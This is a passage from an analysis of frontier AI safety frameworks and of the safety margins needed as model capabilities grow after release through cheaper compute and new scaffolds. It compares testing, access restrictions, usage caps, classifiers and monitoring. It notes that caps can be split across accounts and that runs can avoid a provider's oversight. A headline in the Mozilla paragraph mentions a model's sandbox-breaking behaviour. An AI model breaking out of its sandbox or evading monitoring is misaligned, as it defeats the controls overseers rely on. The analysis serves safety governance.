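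In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the parts on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

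Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began in 2024 with fixed triggers much like Anthropic's. It called for a test for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 revisions replaced these triggers with regular testing and an alert threshold. Google DeepMind sets the threshold below the critical level so that a model triggers the alert before it could reach the critical level between tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold.

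The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, from July 2025, deals most directly with later gains in capability. Companies that sign it must keep a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. Their tests must put as much effort into eliciting a model's abilities as realistic attackers could, and use as much inference compute. They must also update their report to the European Commission if further training, new tools or more inference compute materially change what a model can do.

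| Framework | Elicitation | Margin | New assessment after release | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significant effort" | No figure | Report every 3–6 months; sooner for a much more capable model | Reports changes to its safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Strongest settings and best available scaffolds | No figure; results count as a lower bound | After a significant change in access or an unexpected gain | Follows new elicitation methods |
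| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Scaffolds and other aids likely in real use | Alert threshold below the critical level | Regular; more often if progress speeds up | Reviews safeguards after release |
| EU code, 2025 | Matches realistic attackers | Required, with no figure | After a material change; generally every 6 months for the most capable models | Required while the model is on the market |

None of the four gives a number for the margin, but in practice they differ in who judges it. Companies use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so the Commission can question a margin that looks too small, while Anthropic and OpenAI interpret their own frameworks.

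### How large a margin would have to be

Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt, and gains 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the token budget. If the cost of running it falls tenfold a year, the same money buys about 32 (10^1.5) times as many tokens after 18 months. The score then rises by 1.5 × 12 = 18 points, to 38 per cent, without any change to the model.

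The result depends mainly on how fast the cost falls and how much the user is willing to spend:

| Fall in running cost per year | Score after 18 months, same spending | Score after 18 months, ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 times | 20.5% | 32.5% |
| 5 times | 33% | 45% |
| 10 times | 38% | 50% |

If the developer considers 50 per cent dangerous, its margin at release is 30 points. A margin of M points lasts M ÷ (g × log₁₀ f) years, where g is the gain in points from a tenfold increase in budget and f is the factor by which cost falls each year. Here that is 30 ÷ 12, or two and a half years. If an attacker spends ten times as much as the tester did, only 18 of the 30 points remain at release, and they last 18 months. If somebody also builds a scaffold worth 10 points, the margin lasts eight months, two months longer than a six-month testing interval.

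All of this assumes that the score keeps rising along the same line, reaching 38 per cent at 316 million tokens and 50 per cent at about 3.2 billion. AISI found roughly this pattern in cybersecurity up to 50 million tokens, but on medical questions the models it tested stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. All of this also assumes that the attacker has a checker as good as the one in the test. The least certain assumption is how fast the cost falls. The falls of 5 to 13 times a year apply to buyers who switch to newer models, while the first row of the table shows how the list price of a fixed model changes. Nobody has measured the rate for open-weight models.

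Random error also takes up part of the margin. If a model succeeds on 10 of a test's 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, it scores 20 per cent, but its true success rate could be from about 11 to 33 per cent. That uncertainty is as large as the effect of a year of falling costs.

Margins can be even thinner in practice. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability. In its system card of 9 November, Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold.

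*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day later Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts the company's expected progress as well as its observed progress. A developer could treat later gains in an old model the same way, and act once it expects the model to reach a threshold with next year's scaffolds and prices.

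### The budgets that system cards disclose

Outsiders can work out a margin only if they know how much inference compute was used to get a score, and published benchmark results often omit this. Disclosure is somewhat better in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

For its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran two of its cyber tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, at more than one budget. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi interprets the results as showing that Opus 5 was close to the stronger Mythos 5 when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. A card with only the two-hour scores would have made the models look almost equally capable. The longer budget was still only three times the shorter one, or about half an order of magnitude, which would add about 6 points at 12 points per tenfold increase.

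Hours are also a poor unit for limits on use, because the amount of computation done in an hour varies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. An attacker who pays for it could get as many tokens in six hours as the standard mode produces in fifteen. A two-hour limit will also allow a different amount of computation on next year's hardware, whereas a token limit at least stays fixed for a given model.

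For biology, the important budget is often people's time. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes from the system card, teams of experts had 16 hours for a demanding task. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model remains below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but complains that the company doesn't say what score would have crossed it. Without that score, readers can't work out a margin from the time budget alone.

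### Which tools still work once the weights are public

| Tool | What it helps with | Main weakness | Use for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at several budgets | Longer and repeated attempts | Covers only budgets up to the largest one tested | Yes, before release |
| Extrapolated curves | Budgets just beyond the largest test | The curve may bend | Yes, before release |
| Scheduled re-testing | New scaffolds, further training, lower costs | Finds the gain only after it exists | As a warning only |
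| Caps on effort or spending | Long runs by one customer | Customers can split the work | No |
| Restricted access | Misuse by unknown customers | Depends on vetting and on safeguards that hold | Only until publication |
| Defences in society | Harm from any model | Slow and incomplete | Yes |

A tester can combine the first two methods by running a model at 1 million and 10 million tokens, predicting its score at 100 million, and checking the prediction on a sample of tasks. If the prediction holds, extrapolating by one more order of magnitude is reasonable, but extrapolating by three is mostly guesswork. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety argument.

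Re-testing is the only method that can find gains from techniques nobody had invented at release. It needn't take long, since Land moved his ARC-AGI scaffold to new models within days. A fixed schedule is simple to check but can miss a sudden advance, while a trigger based on events depends on someone noticing the event. A sensible rule would require a test every six months, and an earlier one after a major new scaffold, an offer of fine-tuning or a large price cut. A developer can't withdraw an open model if the result is bad, but it can still tell software companies and health authorities what they now have to defend against.

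Caps are easy to enforce on a single request, but a scaffold can send another. A cap on each account works better, though customers can open several accounts and easily divide parallel attempts among them. A cap meant to limit ability has to be set in tokens or operations, because a spending limit allows more use as prices fall. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a limit of $500 a month allows 12.5 million tokens. If the price fell tenfold, the same limit would allow 125 million.

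Companies rely more on restricting who can use a dangerous function at all. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber ability in Astra. Under this standard, a model must be shown to be safe, which partly substitutes for a margin when nobody can measure how far the model is from the threshold. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

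Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is mainly for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. If a new scaffold makes the model more dangerous, the company can tighten Fable's safeguards or remove a customer's access to Mythos the same day. That flexibility makes restricted access the strongest tool for closed models, as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights.

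Restricting access also gives defenders time. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and repair flaws in its Firefox browser. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 found them at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, a Mozilla engineer says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So software that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain flaws that a later model can find. Open models catch up with the best closed model in roughly four to seven months, so defenders have about that long to fix the flaws the closed model finds and get the updates to users.

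Companies with closed models have some influence over how far open models improve, because open models can be trained on closed models' answers. Anthropic has strengthened its protection against this practice, called distillation, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. This may slow the spread of new abilities to older open models, but it doesn't prevent training on answers that are already public or on answers from strong open models.

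### What large tests cost

Larger budgets make every test more expensive, and a developer may have many models to test. In cybersecurity the cost is modest, at about $10 for AISI's average run and $85 for a simulated network attack with a Claude Opus model. Testers can also reserve the largest budget for the hardest tasks. For example, five attempts at each of 100 tasks, at $10 an attempt, would cost $5,000. Three more attempts at each of the 20 hardest tasks, with ten times the budget per attempt, would add $6,000. Giving all 500 original attempts the larger budget would cost $50,000.

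The objection is stronger for tasks that would take a person weeks. Before a release, even a well-funded tester could make only a few attempts that last as long as the 19-day MirrorCode run. The objection is strongest for studies with human participants, where cheaper tokens hardly help. When Anthropic gave up its three-month schedule, it blamed the strain on its teams and didn't mention the price of computation. For studies with human participants, a longer interval between tests and a wider margin make more sense than frequent repetition.

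### What wide margins block

A wide margin can also block harmless work, as Anthropic has openly accepted. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks", meaning prompts that get around a model's safeguards, while the company works to reduce false alarms. This margin concerns how readily a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, blocks a conversation, rather than the distance between a test score and a threshold. It protects against some of the same errors, though, because a strict classifier still helps if the model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed.

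The safeguards still block some harmless users' requests, but this seems to be happening less often. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60 per cent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. On one benchmark, thezvi notes, the share of tasks that set off the classifiers fell from 42 to 5 per cent with Opus 5. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to block less, considers the new safeguards in Fable 5.2 equally robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks added no protection.

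Fable passes blocked cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so customers still get an answer. This makes a wide safety margin less disruptive for ordinary users, but it is safe only if the older models stay below the dangerous level of capability with today's scaffolds and compute budgets. A developer that uses older models this way therefore has a particular reason to keep re-testing them.

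### Whether expensive runs are too rare or too visible to matter

If a dangerous result takes an enormous run, few people can attempt it, and the company that serves the model will probably notice. In one of the largest known runs, described by BusinessToday, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days, or about 192,000 agent-hours, to build a prototype operating system. Even if each agent wrote only ten tokens a second on average, the output would cost about $280,000 at list price. A provider would notice such a customer, but it might struggle to tell from the volume alone whether the work was harmful.

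Dangerous runs can be far smaller. A cyber run costing $10 or $85 looks like an ordinary day's programming, and the Firefox exploits produced by the open model GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 per release. An attacker doesn't need many successes, because one working exploit can be used against thousands of machines. The attacker can also develop the exploit offline, on a private copy of the software, without alerting a live network's defenders.

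Monitoring also depends on who can see the run. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that the law should require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could check information that outsiders now lack, including how long the tasks in a model's training were, which would help them judge how far the model's curve can safely be extended. They could also see long runs inside the company, but nobody has a comparable view of an open-weight model running on rented or private chips.
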